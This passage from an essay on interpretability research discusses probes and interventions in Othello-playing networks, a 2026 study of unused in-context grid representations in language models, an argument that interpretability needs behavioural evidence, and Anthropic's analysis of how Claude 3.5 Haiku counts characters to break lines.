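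Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks recover only enough of the board to work out the next legal moves, but that can't be the whole explanation for Mamba networks. Like an LSTM, these networks carry a running state from one move to the next and have no other record of the game. Nearly every disc affects the legality of some later move, and the networks' choices were legal 99.9 per cent of the time. Their states must therefore distinguish most boards that differ in such a disc, by the reasoning of the Myhill-Nerode theorem. The states probably contained the missing colours in a form that the further training did not bring out. Here behaviour over a whole game is better evidence of what a network retains than an attempt to read the board directly.

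### A map that goes unused

The Othello interventions are persuasive because models don't use everything a probe can read, as Liao and Cao found with a planet's energy. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found signs of this in language models. They arranged 16 or 25 unrelated words, such as "toy", "ink" and "city", on a grid or along a line. The models saw only a long random walk between adjacent words for the grids, and pairs of neighbouring words for the lines.

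As four open-weight models read more of this text, their activations came to resemble the layout. Words close together on the grid had more similar activations than words far apart. The models were also good at continuing the sequence with a suitable neighbour. But they often failed when the sequence was in a user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, a few formatting markers later. The activations matched the layout equally well in both cases.

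Lepori and colleagues then gave the models a rule to work out from examples. Each example might pair a word with the word two places below it on the grid, and the model had to do the same for a new word. The open-weight models did poorly, and one of their better results was about 40 per cent correct on the smaller grid. Some of them scored over 75 per cent when the researchers listed the coordinates of every word, so the rule itself wasn't too hard. The words' activations also reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call a representation "inert" in a context if a researcher can read it but the model doesn't use it there.

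They also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering. These models did better with lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the result is weak evidence about what current models can do.

Lepori and colleagues based their conclusion that the models weren't using the grid mainly on the models' failure. They didn't alter the grid in the activations to see what changed, a weakness the Othello experiments don't share. The grid may also be less of an achievement than it looks, because neighbours on the grid are also neighbours in the text. A model that merely blended each word's activations with those of the preceding words would therefore produce some of the same pattern. To meet the condition "learned", the pattern would have to go beyond what such blending can produce.

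### Why evidence from inside needs behaviour

The evidence that these grids went unused came largely from behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that interpretability generally depends on behavioural evidence. They focus mainly on whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. Many researchers look for an internal state that meets a list of conditions, such as being accurate and guiding the output, and call it a belief.

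Friedman and Duede object that other states could meet the same conditions. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that a client is innocent, without believing it, and this acceptance guides what the lawyer says there much as a belief would. The difference appears only outside the trial, because a belief responds to evidence and stays the same across situations, while an acceptance depends on what is practically at stake. A probe fitted to statements labelled true and false can't separate the two. To do that, a researcher would have to change the evidence and the stakes and see how the system responds.

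They support the argument with a case from neuroscience. Some fish produce weak electric fields and find objects in the dark by sensing how the objects distort them. Researchers had mapped one of the fish's responses using electrical signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals come mainly from other fish, and that prey produce small local ones. They discovered the fish's mechanism for filtering local signals only when they used such signals themselves, and they wouldn't have known what to look for without watching the fish hunt.

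This is a good reason to study behaviour first, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. They knew what the network was doing before they looked inside, and each intervention was also a test of behaviour, because the rules of the game determined which moves should change. Nobody has equivalent rules for what a belief should do, so probes for beliefs are less well supported than probes for discs.

Friedman and Duede also suggest that scientists can answer many of the most pressing questions about language models from their behaviour, largely setting aside what happens inside. That is harder to accept, because although more taxi rides would have revealed more failures of the random-walk network in Manhattan, researchers had to examine its activations to find that it often had the streets right and the taxi's position wrong. Friedman and Duede do think that internal methods can produce important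 results, but they don't expect those methods to provide the largest part of the answer.

### Counting characters to the end of a line

Looking inside a model can also suggest behavioural tests that nobody would otherwise have tried. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model has to start a new line when the next word won't fit. People can see whether a word will fit, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, so it has to add up their lengths.

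The researchers found a running count of the characters in the current line. The activations for different counts lie along a curve in a few dimensions, with nearby counts close together. Particular features respond to particular ranges of the count, much as place cells respond to parts of a track. The model also represents the width of the line. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier tokens, twist the count curve so that comparing it with the width gives an estimate of the space left.

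The model then represents the space left and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so a weighted sum is enough to tell words that fit from words that don't. If there are 9 characters left and the next word takes up 11 with its space, 11 − 9 is more than zero and the line should end.

The results of interventions were consistent with this account. When the researchers changed the part of the activations that held the count, the model's predictions of where the line should end changed too. They also used what they had learned about the attention heads to create the equivalent of an optical illusion. Adding certain short strings, such as "@@", to the text drew the heads' attention away from the start of the line and disrupted the model's line breaks.
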